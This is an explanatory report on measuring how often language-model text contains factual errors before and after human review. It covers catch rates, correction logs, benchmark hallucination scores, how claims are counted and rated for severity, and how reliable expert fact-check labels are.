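# Estimating how accurate language model text is before and after human review

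## The two error rates and what lies between them

A language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, can produce a fluent article on almost any subject, but some of its statements may be false. Organisations that publish such text therefore often have people check it first. Trattner (2026), in *I have a front-row seat to Norway’s cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment*, describes a newsroom that uses AI on more than 200 stories a day while a person still checks every one. Two error rates describe how well this kind of process works: how often the drafts are wrong, and how often the published text is still wrong.

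A hypothetical publisher uses a language model to write 500 articles, each with 40 checkable claims, for a total of 20,000 claims. People review all the claims before release. The publisher says its articles are "about 90% accurate before review and 99% after", and gives no further detail.

A claim here is a single statement that someone can check as true or false, such as "the bridge opened in 1932" but not "the bridge is beautiful." A sentence can contain several claims. For example, "the bridge opened in 1932 and cost four million pounds" contains two, and one may be right while the other is wrong.

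The pre-review error rate, *e*, is the share of claims that are wrong in the model's original text. The post-review error rate is the share that are wrong in the text readers get, after people have checked and changed it. The review gap is the first rate minus the second. For the invented publisher, the rates are 10% and 1%, or 2,000 wrong claims before review and 200 after, so the gap is nine percentage points. This is a tenfold reduction in errors, though it looks smaller when stated as a rise in accuracy from 90% to 99%.

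Researchers have measured both error rates for other kinds of text. Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, measured them for medical notes that doctors dictated and software transcribed. They randomly sampled 217 notes from two American health care organisations, made a reference transcript of each by replaying the recording, and counted the differences between that transcript and each version of the note. The software's text had 7.4 errors per 100 words. The rate fell to 0.4 after a professional transcriptionist edited the text, and to 0.3 in the version the physician signed.

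That is a steeper fall than the publisher's, so a tenfold reduction is not obviously unrealistic. But the comparison favors the publisher, because transcription errors are easier to catch. A transcriptionist can check the text against the recording, and some of the software's mistakes were plain nonsense ("cereal" for "serial"). A false date in a model-written article looks just like a true one, so the reviewer has to find evidence to check it.

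The gap between the two rates also shows only the net effect of review, which is errors removed minus errors added. A review that removes many errors but adds some can produce the same gap as one that removes fewer and adds none. Zhou and colleagues kept a separate category for spelling mistakes that transcriptionists made while editing.

### What can happen to a claim

A reviewer either flags a claim as wrong or lets it pass, and the claim is in fact either wrong or correct. For example, a reviewer might flag 5 claims in one of the publisher's articles, which has 40 claims, 4 of them wrong.

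| | Reviewer flags it | Reviewer lets it pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claim is wrong** | 3 caught errors | 1 miss | 4 |
| **Claim is correct** | 2 false alarms | 34 correct claims passed | 36 |
| **Total** | 5 | 35 | 40 |

The catch rate, *s*, is the share of wrong claims that the reviewer flags, here 3 out of 4, or 75%. The false alarm rate, *f*, is the share of correct claims that the reviewer flags as wrong, here 2 out of 36, or about 6%. Each rate uses only one row of the table.

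People often divide by the column totals instead and give the result a similar name. In the example, two of the five flags were mistaken, which is 40%, but the false alarm rate is 6%. Similarly, one of the 35 passed claims is wrong, which is about 3%, but the reviewer missed 25% of the errors. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) use "miss rate" for the share of accepted claims that are wrong, which corresponds to the 3% here. A reader who took it for the share of errors missed would greatly overestimate how well the checker catches errors.

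In this report, a positive is a claim flagged as wrong, just as a positive medical test is one that finds the disease. A false positive is therefore a false alarm, and a false negative is a miss. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) also treats a hallucination (a statement that a model makes up or gets wrong) as a positive, so "recall" in that paper means the catch rate.

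Other papers use the opposite convention. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) describe a program that checks claims against a source document, and their "true positive" is a supported claim that the program keeps. They report that two of the models inside it each keep about 89% of supported claims and catch about 67% of unsupported ones, which in the terms above means a false alarm rate of about 11% and a catch rate of about 67%. *EAVer* (2026) instead reports a "false support rate", the share of unsupported claims that a checker labels as supported, which is one minus the catch rate.

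The reversal can make a weak checker look strong. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025) reports 2,340 true positives and 288 false positives on 3,786 statements, a precision of 89%. A positive there is a statement that the checker accepts, so the 288 false positives are unsupported statements it missed. The paper's other scores imply that there were about 944 unsupported statements in total and that the checker caught about 656 of them. Its catch rate was therefore about 69%, well below its precision.

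### Flagging is not correcting

The table stops at the flag. What readers get depends on the edit that follows, and an edit can go wrong in two ways.

A failed correction replaces one wrong claim with another. For example, a draft might say that a bridge opened in 1932, and the reviewer changes it to 1934 when the true year is 1933. The share of caught errors that end this way is *w*. A harmful change happens when the reviewer raises a false alarm about a correct claim and makes it wrong. The share of false alarms that lead to a harmful change is *d*.

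Suppose that in the article above, one of the three caught errors gets a wrong replacement and one of the two false alarms leads to a harmful change. The released article then has three errors, down from four: one missed error, one failed correction and one harmful change. The reviewer caught 75% of the errors, but the error rate fell only from 10% to 7.5%. The failure shares in this example are deliberately high so that their effect is visible in a single article.

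Masimov and colleagues studied both kinds of failure in a fully automated system. One model answered 160 cardiology questions, a second checked each claim in the answers against medical guidelines, and the first rewrote whatever the second had refuted, for up to three rounds. The researchers audited all 606 first-round flags by hand and found that only 284 pointed to a real error.

They then grouped repeated flags of the same claim and followed each group to the final answer. In 75 groups, the claim agreed with the guidelines and the checker had flagged it wrongly. Fifteen of those, a fifth, ended as harmful changes, and another 17 ended in a weaker wording that the checker no longer flagged. Of the 59 groups that were genuine errors, 38 ended with no error and 4 ended with an error introduced by the rewriting. Across all runs, the final answers still contained 49 genuine errors, 17 of them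 created by correction.

Those proportions should not carry over to human reviewers, because the rewriting model was told to fix whatever the checker refuted, whereas a person who looks up a flagged claim may find that it was right and leave it alone. But people can also turn a false alarm into a new error, particularly where one person flags claims and another edits them.

A reviewer can also delete a doubtful claim. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that trains a model to maintain, retract or correct each of its own suspect statements. The system grades retractions and corrections separately, because a good correction has to supply a new fact that is true. Deletion avoids the risk of introducing a new error, but it removes content and reduces the number of claims over which the error rate is calculated. If the publisher's reviewers cut 1,800 wrong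 claims and corrected none, 200 errors would remain among 18,200 claims, and the publisher could still say "99% accurate".

### What the publisher's statement implies

If reviewers delete no claims, the total stays at 20,000. The simplest way for them to get from 2,000 wrong claims to 200 is to replace 1,800 of the errors (nine in ten) with true claims and introduce no errors into the 18,000 claims that were already correct.

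The errors left after review are the misses, the failed corrections and the harmful changes added together, so more of one kind leaves room for fewer of the others. If reviewers spoil 100 correct claims, about one in 180, they must properly fix 95% of the original errors to reach the target. If they spoil 200, they must fix all of them. If one correction in ten fails, they must catch every error and make no harmful changes.

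Because of rounding, "99%" could also mean anything from 98.5% to 99.5%, or from 300 wrong claims down to 100. The 90% figure is approximate too, since it is given as "about" 90%.

Someone deciding whether to believe the statement first needs to know what the publisher counted. If 1% of claims are wrong and the errors fall at random, about a third of the 500 articles still contain at least one. The same text can therefore be described as "99% accurate" or as having an error in one article in three. The unit is easily lost when a result is cited. Zhou and colleagues found that the share of notes with at least one clinically significant error fell from 63.6% to 7.8%. *For the record*, a 2026 review of voice technology in health care, reports the same percentages as a fall in clinically significant errors, without mentioning that they are shares of notes. The number of these errors fell from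 468 to 21, a larger proportional drop.

The publisher's 10% is only as reliable as the sample behind it. The publisher may have checked a random selection from all 500 articles, a handful that an editor liked, or none. Hobbs and Hinson quote hallucination rates of 6.5% to 19.2% for the newest models from four leading companies, on an October 2026 test in which models summarise a document. The 10% falls within that range, but the range can't substitute for a check of the publisher's own articles, because writing them is a different task.

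Even a random sample gives only an estimate, so a careful report adds a confidence interval. A 95% confidence interval is a range computed from a sample by a method that captures the true value in 95% of samples. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* and *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* both explain that the 95% describes the method. Any one interval either contains the true value or does not.

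Small samples give wide intervals. When a physician rechecked 100 claims that the cardiology checker had accepted, Masimov and colleagues estimated that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong, with an interval from 0.7% to 6.7%. A publisher with a similar interval for its post-review error rate could not tell whether the rate was 1% or 6%.

The measured error rates also depend on who decides which claims are wrong. Each claim in an evaluation needs a reference label, the verdict taken as the truth. If the publisher's own reviewers supply these labels, every error they missed counts as correct, and the released text looks more accurate than it is. Separate judges help, but they also miss errors. In the dictation study, each of two trained annotators overlooked about a fifth of the errors that the other had found.

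The last factor is the skill of the reviewers, who must catch at least nine errors in ten on the publisher's figures. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) found that individual raters judged 75.1% of AI-written sentences correctly. In *DeepFact*, Huang (2026) reports 60.8% for unassisted specialists on claims from research reports. Both figures measure accuracy over all the items judged, not the share of errors caught. A reviewer who approved all 20,000 of the publisher's claims would catch no errors but still be 90% accurate, because about 18,000 of the claims are correct.

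## Why figures given without a formal evaluation are unreliable

The invented publisher has not said where its 90% and 99% come from. In a formal evaluation, someone draws claims at random from the articles, checks whether each one is true, and counts the false ones. A publisher that has not done this may base its figure on a few articles an editor has read, the log of corrections, the reviewers' confidence in their own work, the model's answer when asked how accurate it is, or the model's score on a published test. Any of these can produce a figure that is far off, and often nobody can tell whether it is too high or too low.

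### Spot checks

Finding no errors in an article is weaker evidence of its accuracy than it seems. Suppose that 10% of the model's claims are wrong and that an editor notices half of the errors, or about one for every 20 claims. A 40-claim article would contain four errors on average, but if errors fall at random, the editor would have a 13% chance of noticing none.

People notice the errors that are easier to spot. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* points out that obvious inventions are easy to catch, and that the problem is false answers that sound convincing.

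An accuracy figure also depends on which articles the editor checks. Editors may prefer familiar subjects, and the model may also do better on those. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) asked models short questions about little-known artworks and research papers, some real and some made up. The models tended to guess about the real ones and were more likely to decline to answer about the made-up ones. Errors may therefore cluster in the subjects that an editor knows least about.

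Estimates based on user complaints, by contrast, overstate the error rate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test on ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported factual errors by earlier models. OpenAI expects error rates on these conversations to be much higher than in ordinary use and warns readers not to treat them as typical.

### The correction log

A log of what reviewers changed looks more reliable because it is a count. If the publisher's log lists 1,200 changed claims out of 20,000, reviewers changed 6% of the claims, but the share that were wrong may differ.

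But some changed claims were wrong claims that a reviewer caught, and others were correct claims that a reviewer altered anyway. If reviewers change every error they catch, then

share changed = *e* × *s* + (1 − *e*) × *a*

where *e* is the pre-review error rate, *s* is the catch rate and *a* is the share of correct claims that reviewers alter. This last quantity is not the false alarm rate, because a reviewer can reword a correct claim without thinking it wrong, or leave a flagged one unchanged.

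The publisher knows only that the left side is 6%. One equation cannot fix three unknowns, so very different situations produce the same log:

| Error rate before review | Catch rate | Correct claims altered | Changes in the log | Wrong claims left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 100% | none | 1,200 errors caught | none |
| 8% | 60% | 1.3% | 960 errors caught, about 240 correct claims altered | 640 (3.2%) |
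| 12% | 50% | none | 1,200 errors caught | 1,200 (6%) |

The last column assumes no failed corrections and no harmful changes. Even so, the share of wrong claims in the released text ranges from zero to one in 17. The same log could also result from drafts with no errors, if reviewers had reworded 6% of the claims for style.

Comparing logs over time does not remove the problem. If the next 500 articles produce only 600 changes, the model may have improved, or tired reviewers may be catching half as many errors as before. A publisher that assumes the model has improved might cut back on review just when the reviewers have started to miss more errors.

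A publisher that had measured *s* and *a* separately could solve the equation for the error rate: *e* = (share changed − *a*) / (*s* − *a*). With a catch rate of 60% and 1.3% of correct claims altered, the error rate is 8%. If the catch rate were really 50%, the error rate would be 9.7%.

The log limits how much review can have improved accuracy. Each changed claim removes at most one error, so 1,200 changes can have raised accuracy by at most six percentage points, but the publisher's figures imply a rise of nine. Rounding does not explain the difference, because even if the released text is only 98.5% accurate, the drafts must already have been at least 92.5% accurate. Either the log is incomplete or at least one of the publisher's figures is wrong.

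### What edits count

In doctors' notes, for example, edits and errors can be only loosely connected. Some clinics use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note for the doctor to correct. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which 31 volunteer physicians produced 7,545 notes this way and rated 356 of the drafts.

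Those 356 were not a random sample. The organisers asked each physician to rate 10 of their own notes on each of two days, and most rated fewer. The physicians found omissions in 18% of the rated notes, made-up information in 11.5%, and errors that risked serious harm in 5.3%. About two thirds of the notes got a perfect score.

The physicians edited far more often than those ratings suggest. The software vendor supplied editing figures for 960 notes, and physicians had changed something in 85% of them. The rated notes and these 960 are different sets, so the comparison is rough. The mismatch was sharper among the ear, nose and throat specialists, who gave all 26 of their rated notes a perfect score but changed a median of 34% of the words in the notes for which the vendor had figures. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one physician to 69.3% for another. The same tool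 is unlikely to have made 36 times as many errors for one doctor as for another, so differences in editing habits are a likelier explanation.

*What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares the drafts and final versions of 200 notes from the University of California, Irvine, all chosen because clinicians had edited them. Many edits changed a drug dose, a date or a test order, and some of these probably fixed mistakes. Others made a correct statement more specific ("epilepsy" became "refractory focal epilepsy"), softened it ("due to" became "likely due to"), replaced a brand name with the generic name of the same drug, or turned a paragraph into a list.

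Sorting the edits by subject would not identify the errors. About 26% of the edited passages involved a diagnosis, but a doctor who edits a diagnosis may be correcting it or just adding detail. Guo and colleagues did not check whether the drafts or the revisions were right, and they had no recordings of the consultations, so it is impossible to tell from their data how many edits fixed an error. The number of edits also depends on how they are counted, since the same notes contain 1,804 word-level changes or 713 edited passages.

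### Reviewers' confidence and the model's

Reviewers don't know about the errors they miss. Someone who finds four errors in an article and overlooks another four knows only about the four they found, and has no reason to feel less sure unless somebody checks the released text and reports back. The specialists in Huang's study were highly confident, although they judged only 60.8% of claims correctly. Axios also cites a March 2026 paper that found some service workers did not check AI-generated content mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors.

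Fluent, confident wording makes this worse, because readers who trust it are relying on a weak sign of accuracy. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) examined how GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, worded its answers to exam questions. About 15% of its strongly worded answers were wrong, and it was only slightly more accurate when it sounded sure than when it hedged. For the Llama models in the study, accuracy did not differ significantly between the two.

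Longer answers can score higher even when graders follow written criteria. OpenAI notes that they have more chances to meet the criteria in HealthBench, a set of health conversations with grading criteria written by physicians, and it adjusts the scores for length. On the professional version of the test, the adjustment lowered GPT-5.5's score from 57.2 to 51.8. A reviewer with no written criteria could easily mistake a thorough-looking article for an accurate one.

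The publisher could also ask the model how accurate its articles are, but the answer would be more generated text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that models learn how people talk when they feel sure, which is different from learning how often those people are right. If the model answers "about 90%", that number may not be based on any count of its errors.

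A more promising idea is to ask the model for its confidence in each claim and send only the doubtful ones to reviewers, but this works only if the model is less confident when it is wrong. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found no clear difference between the confidence that models reported in right and wrong answers. Models also reported more confidence in an answer when it was presented as their own. For some wrong answers, confidence was near zero when the answer appeared to come from a user and up to 60% when it appeared to come from the model.

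In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models were given the narrow task of guessing an author's age from a piece of writing, and three of them tended to be more confident when they were wrong. A person who checked only those three models' low-confidence answers would have been checking the ones more likely to be right. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported a related problem in a newer model in July 2026. Claude Opus 5 had stated answers confidently while unsure of them in a surprising number of cases.

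Developers can adjust a model's stated confidence to match how often the model is right, but only if they have a set of claims that someone has already marked true or false. Marking those claims is most of the work of the evaluation that the publisher skipped.

### Borrowed benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers. A publisher might look up its model's error rate on a benchmark and quote that, but one model can have many error rates.

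GPT-5-thinking, a 2025 OpenAI model, is no longer current, but its results illustrate the range well. Fan and colleagues tested it on their own benchmark, HalluHard, and cite its results on two older benchmarks. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* adds a figure from ordinary use.

| Test | Web search | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact: long answers on well-documented topics | No | About 1% of claims wrong (GPT-5 family) | Fan and colleagues |
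| Ordinary ChatGPT conversations | Yes | 4.5% of claims wrong | OpenAI |
| SimpleQA: short factual questions | Yes | 4.9% of questions not answered correctly | Fan and colleagues |
| HalluHard: conversations on law, medicine, research and coding | No | 64.8% average hallucination rate | Fan and colleagues |

HalluHard is harder than the other tests, and its scoring is stricter. Outside the coding questions, the model must cite a source for each factual claim, and the claim counts as a hallucination if the source does not exist or does not support it. A true statement with a bad citation therefore counts against the model. Coding answers are scored as whole responses, so the average in the table combines a rate per claim with a rate per response. The publisher's 10% is the share of claims that are false, which differs from both rates.

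Web search can change the result as much as the choice of questions can. Claude Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate on HalluHard was 60.0% without search and 30.2% with it. The rate fell from 85.6% to 29.2% on medical guidelines but rose from 25.7% to 29.0% on coding. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that the same model's accuracy on Google's FACTS benchmark was 30.6% from memory and 73.2% with search, though the two figures come from different questions. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports a 49% hallucination rate on SimpleQA for the August 2025 version of GPT-5, about ten times the share of questions that GPT-5-thinking failed to answer correctly with search.

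Refusals complicate the figures further, because a model that declines to answer is neither right nor wrong. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics that models answer from memory. On the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of questions correctly and has a net score of 67, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. It therefore answers about 12% of questions wrongly, and the other 9% are refusals or partial answers. The site's "hallucination rate" divides the wrong answers by all those that were not fully correct, which gives 12 out of 21, or roughly 57%. Someone could quote either 12% or 57% for the same model.

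Two Gemini 4 models have the lowest hallucination rates on the same test, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is third at 8%. A model can reach a low rate by declining whatever it cannot answer, even if that is most of the test. Counting only correct answers has the opposite fault, since it does not penalize wrong guesses. In a September 2025 post quoted in Futurism's *Lie With A Smile*, OpenAI complained that most evaluations encourage guessing.

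How refusals are counted can reverse a ranking of models. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measured how often five models recommended software packages that do not exist. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate of the five as a share of packages mentioned (5.02%) but the lowest as a share of responses (2.15%), mainly because it refused almost a third of the requests.

Two organisations can also get different scores from nominally the same test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives Claude Mythos 5.1 a net score of 0.57 on AA-Omniscience, or 57 on Artificial Analysis' scale. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* board for the same month gave Claude Fable 5.1 43. The two are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic used only the public questions, and Fable can pass a blocked question to a less capable model. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed the questions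 that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores although the models had not changed.

None of these tests involves writing a 40-claim article. A model writing an article can leave out facts it is likely to get wrong, whereas a benchmark question requires a particular fact. Benchmark designers also look for questions that current models get wrong. For both reasons, the harder benchmarks probably overstate the error rate of routine articles. But articles about obscure local history could easily have an error rate above the 1% measured on LongFact.

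### What an informal figure is good for

A formal evaluation takes time, and a guess can help the publisher decide where to spend it. The publisher could write: "We guess that 5% to 15% of the claims in our drafts are wrong. This is based on our correction log and a few articles, not on a random sample." This range is a judgement, not a confidence interval, but it helps with planning because it implies that a check of 200 random claims would find about 10 to 30 errors.

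Edit counts can also warn of problems. Taylor and colleagues recommend tracking the share of notes that physicians edit heavily and the share they leave untouched, because a shift in either may be an early sign that physicians are reviewing less carefully. The publisher could track edits by subject. If its history articles drew three times as many corrections as its sports articles, it could reasonably sample the history articles first, even though the history reviewer might simply be more careful.

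## Deciding what counts as an error and who settles it

Before the publisher checks a sample of its articles, it has to decide what to count, what makes a claim wrong, and whose verdict is final. These choices can greatly raise or lower the error rate without any change to the articles. A publisher that makes them after seeing the results can pick the rules that give the best figure.

### Claims or whole sentences

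Suppose an article contains the sentence "The stone bridge, designed by Clara Holt, opened in 1932 and cost four million pounds." It contains four claims, about the material, the designer, the year and the cost. If the bridge opened in 1933 and the other claims are correct, the error rate for this sentence is 25% when a reviewer judges each claim separately and 100% when the reviewer judges the sentence as a whole.

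The gap is smaller over a full article. If 10 such sentences contain 40 claims and four of the claims are wrong, the claim error rate is 10%. The sentence error rate is 10% if all four errors are in one sentence and 40% if they are in four different ones. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) reports a similar difference for a set of real-world claims, where 20.3% of the whole claims were false, compared with 8.3% of their parts.

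The practice of counting very small claims goes back to FActScore, a method that Min and colleagues introduced in 2023. As *OpenFActScore* (2025) explains, the method first splits a text into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information, and then checks each one against a reference source:

FActScore = facts that the source supports / all facts in the text

The method assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that every fact matters equally, and that the source never contradicts itself. Ordinary articles can break all three assumptions.

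Later methods keep the two steps but change the unit, because very small facts lose their context. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026), in *TriQua*, compare how three methods handle the sentence "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." RefChecker produces three facts, but the first, "France has a population of 64.5 million", omits the year and the exclusion. VeriScore keeps the sentence as one claim, so a wrong year makes the whole claim wrong. TriQua treats the population as the core fact, attaches the year and the exclusion as qualifiers, and scores each part separately. A wrong year then counts as one error in three, and the checker still has the context.

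None of these has become the standard. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes newer systems that learn how finely to split a text for a particular checker, because the best claim size depends on the checker.

Splitting text into claims can also introduce errors. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers examined 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers. One claim misstated the answer it came from, and 13 were unclear without the surrounding text. *DecMetrics* (2025) warns of a subtler failure, in which the splitting model corrects a wrong birth date and the checker then passes a claim that the text never made.

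Judging whole sentences avoids these problems, which is partly why Huang's team did so. But the checker then has to verify every part of each sentence. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that its system tended to accept multi-part statements when the evidence supported only some of the parts.

The publisher should probably count claims, each with any date, place or condition a checker needs to judge it. The publisher also needs a rule for repeated claims, since an article might give the same wrong opening year three times. Liu and colleagues counted a repeated fact once, which brought their scores closer to human scores.

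### False, unsupported or disputed

A checker may find a source that contradicts a claim, no evidence either way, or good sources that disagree. Huang's team labels a sentence "contradictory" if a reliable source refutes any part of it and no equally strong source supports that part. If nothing refutes the sentence but the evidence for some part is missing or unclear, the team labels it "inconclusive". For scoring, the team merges the two labels into "unsupported".

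Other studies merge their labels differently. Jain and colleagues let raters choose between "inaccurate", "unsupported" and "disputed", then counted all three as inaccurate, along with sentences that raters said needed no source. When Huang's team tested its own checker on Factcheck-Bench, an older dataset, it followed an earlier study in counting partly supported claims as true and leaving out unsupported ones.

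The publisher's 10% could consist of 6% of claims that a source contradicts, 3% that have no evidence either way and 1% on which sources disagree. Counting only the contradicted claims would turn "90% accurate" into "94% accurate". The publisher should therefore record the three groups separately and say which of them its headline figure counts as errors. A claim with no evidence may well be true, particularly in local history, where the only record might be on paper in an archive.

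Some sentences make no checkable claim. Huang's team excludes headings, statements of intention, research questions, opinions, lists of citations and speculation. If an article had 40 checkable claims, 4 of them wrong, counting 10 opinions as correct claims would lower the error rate from 10% to 8%.

### Severity, omissions and citations

A misspelled street name and a wrong drug dose each add one to a simple error count. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises a study in which Asgari and colleagues separated serious errors from the rest in model-written clinical notes. Clinicians labelled 12,999 sentences and found that 1.47% contained invented or inaccurate information. They judged 44% of those errors serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment, which is about 0.65% of all sentences.

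Graders need the severity scale in advance, because it is tempting to call an embarrassing error minor. *Cross-linguistic differences in responses to patient queries on osteonecrosis* used a fixed scale from 0 to 3 and called a response "unsafe" only at levels 2 and 3. It separately reported level 1, which covered minor omissions unlikely to delay care. The publisher could do something similar, as long as it also reports the total number of errors.

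An error's severity also differs from the claim's importance to the article. Huang's team rates claims from 1 (irrelevant) to 5 (the whole argument depends on it). Reviewers can use that scale to decide which claims to check first, but a wrong dose in a passing remark could still hurt someone.

Omissions need a different method because there is no claim to mark. They can even raise a score such as FActScore, since a short, cautious text makes fewer claims that could be wrong. To count omissions, somebody first has to write down what the text should contain. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, a study of hospital discharge instructions, defines an omission as important clinical information that appears in the reference text, is necessary for safe care, and is missing from the model's version.

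The publisher has no reference text, so an editor would have to list the essential points for each sampled article before reading it. The list for the bridge might include its closure to traffic in 2019. The omission rate is the number of listed points missing from the articles divided by the total number listed. Some automated methods set a target number of facts instead, but Liu and colleagues object that choosing the target adds another subjective judgement.

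Omissions should be reported separately from wrong claims, because wrong claims are a share of the claims in the text, while omissions are a share of the points it should contain. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* counted inaccuracies, inventions and omissions separately in summaries of 100 hospital visits. Reporting them separately also makes it possible to see when reviewers have lowered the claim error rate by deleting essential claims.

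Citations also need their own count, because a true claim can have a bad reference, as on HalluHard. In *AI in conjunctivitis research*, the "hallucination rate" is the share of references that are fake or inaccurate. A checker can record whether the claim is true, whether the cited source exists, and whether the source supports the claim. But when a sentence names its source as part of the claim, naming the wrong source makes the claim itself false. For example, "Holt's diary gives the cost as four million pounds" is false if the figure comes from a newspaper, even if the figure is right.

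### From claims to articles

Readers usually care whether the article in front of them contains a mistake. If each of its *n* claims has the same chance *e* of being wrong, and errors are independent, then

share of articles with at least one error = 1 − (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>

For articles with 40 claims, even low claim error rates affect many articles:

| Claims that are wrong | Average errors per article | Articles with at least one error |
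|---|---|---|
| 8% | 3.2 | about 96% |
| 4.6% | 1.8 | about 85% |
| 1% | 0.4 | about 33% |

Errors are rarely independent, though. If a model's text confuses two bridges, the year, the designer and the cost may all be wrong, and an obscure subject can produce errors throughout an article. This clustering means fewer articles contain errors. If all 200 errors left in the publisher's released text fell at random within just 50 of the 500 articles, about 10% of the articles would contain an error instead of 33%. In the extreme case, all 200 errors would be in five articles, and every claim in those five would be wrong. If the errors were spread as evenly as possible, 200 articles, or 40%, would have one each.

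Clustering matters less at high error rates, because most articles contain an error anyway. Suppose 8% of claims are wrong overall, but the rate is 24% in a fifth of the articles and 4% in the rest. About 84% of the articles contain at least one error, compared with 96% if every article had the same rate. The formula is therefore only a rough guide, and when the publisher checks complete articles, it should count the ones with errors directly.

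Length also affects how likely a text is to contain an error. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the model's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than its predecessor's, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI attributes this to the newer model making more claims per response. Similarly, if the publisher cut its released error rate from 1% to 0.77% but lengthened its articles from 40 claims to 52, a third of the articles would still contain an error.

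Severity can complicate the comparison further. OpenAI reported that 4.5% of GPT-5-thinking's claims were wrong and that 4.8% of its responses contained a major error. The responses averaged 7.2 correct claims, so if errors were independent, about 29% of responses would have contained at least one. The reported 4.8% is much lower, which could mean that most errors were minor, that they clustered in the same responses, or both. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) uses the same two measures, but OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra counts a response as wrong if it contains any error, so readers can't compare its response error rate with the earlier ones.

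A study can also allow a few errors per document. *Voice-Based Structured Nursing Documentation Using Automatic Speech Recognition and Large Language Models* reports both the share of notes with any unsupported claim and the share with more than 5% of claims unsupported. Under the 5% threshold, one of the publisher's 40-claim articles would fail only if it had three or more errors. If each claim independently had a 1% chance of containing an error, fewer than 1% of articles would fail under that threshold, but 33% would fail if no errors were allowed.

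*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* notes that studies of medical summaries report hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. The lowest figure matches the share of sentences in which Asgari and colleagues found hallucinations. *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases* counts whole responses instead, and finds hallucinations in 685 of 1,876 (37%). The models and tasks also differed, but a per-response rate would probably be higher than a per-sentence rate even for the same text.

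### How reliable are expert labels?

All of these counts depend on reference labels, and specialists in the subject seem the obvious people to supply them. To test how well they do this, Huang's team recruited PhD students in fields such as control theory, environmental engineering and public health. Each student wrote six research questions in an area where they had published as first author, and AI research tools answered the questions in long reports with citations. Each student then chose the three reports they felt most confident about checking.

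The researchers sampled 40 claims per report, favouring those that mattered most to the argument and those that an automated checker doubted. About a quarter of the items specialists saw were hidden tests with known answers. The researchers made wrong claims by altering real sentences, for example by swapping the findings of two papers or changing "one per 1,000" bacterial cells to "one in every 300". For the correct claims, they chose narrow statements and confirmed that the cited source supported them. They planned one supported claim for every four unsupported ones. The specialists knew about the hidden tests and knew that their full pay depended on passing them.

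The 60.8% accuracy mentioned earlier is the specialists' score on these hidden claims when they worked alone. In each of the three auditing rounds that followed, an automated checker gave a verdict with evidence, and the specialist changed the existing label only if the checker's case was stronger. The researchers warned the specialists that both they and the checkers made mistakes, but did not say how good each checker was. Each round used a stronger checker, and accuracy rose to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%.

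The paper also shows who corrected or misled whom. The totals match the first audit round:

| Specialist alone | Checker | Specialist after audit | Share of hidden claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 44.8% |
| Wrong | Right | Right (corrected) | 22.4% |
| Right | Wrong | Right (resisted) | 13.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 11.2% |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong (rejected good advice) | 5.6% |
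| Right | Wrong | Wrong (misled) | 2.8% |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 0.0% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0.0% |

The specialists accepted the checker's correction in four out of five cases where only the checker was right, and kept their own answer slightly more often where only they were right. They fixed none of the claims that both they and the checker had got wrong.

The study had no comparison group that rechecked the same claims without a checker, so some of the improvement could come from a second look alone. The last row of the table suggests that a second look did little by itself, although the claims that both sides got wrong may have been the hardest.

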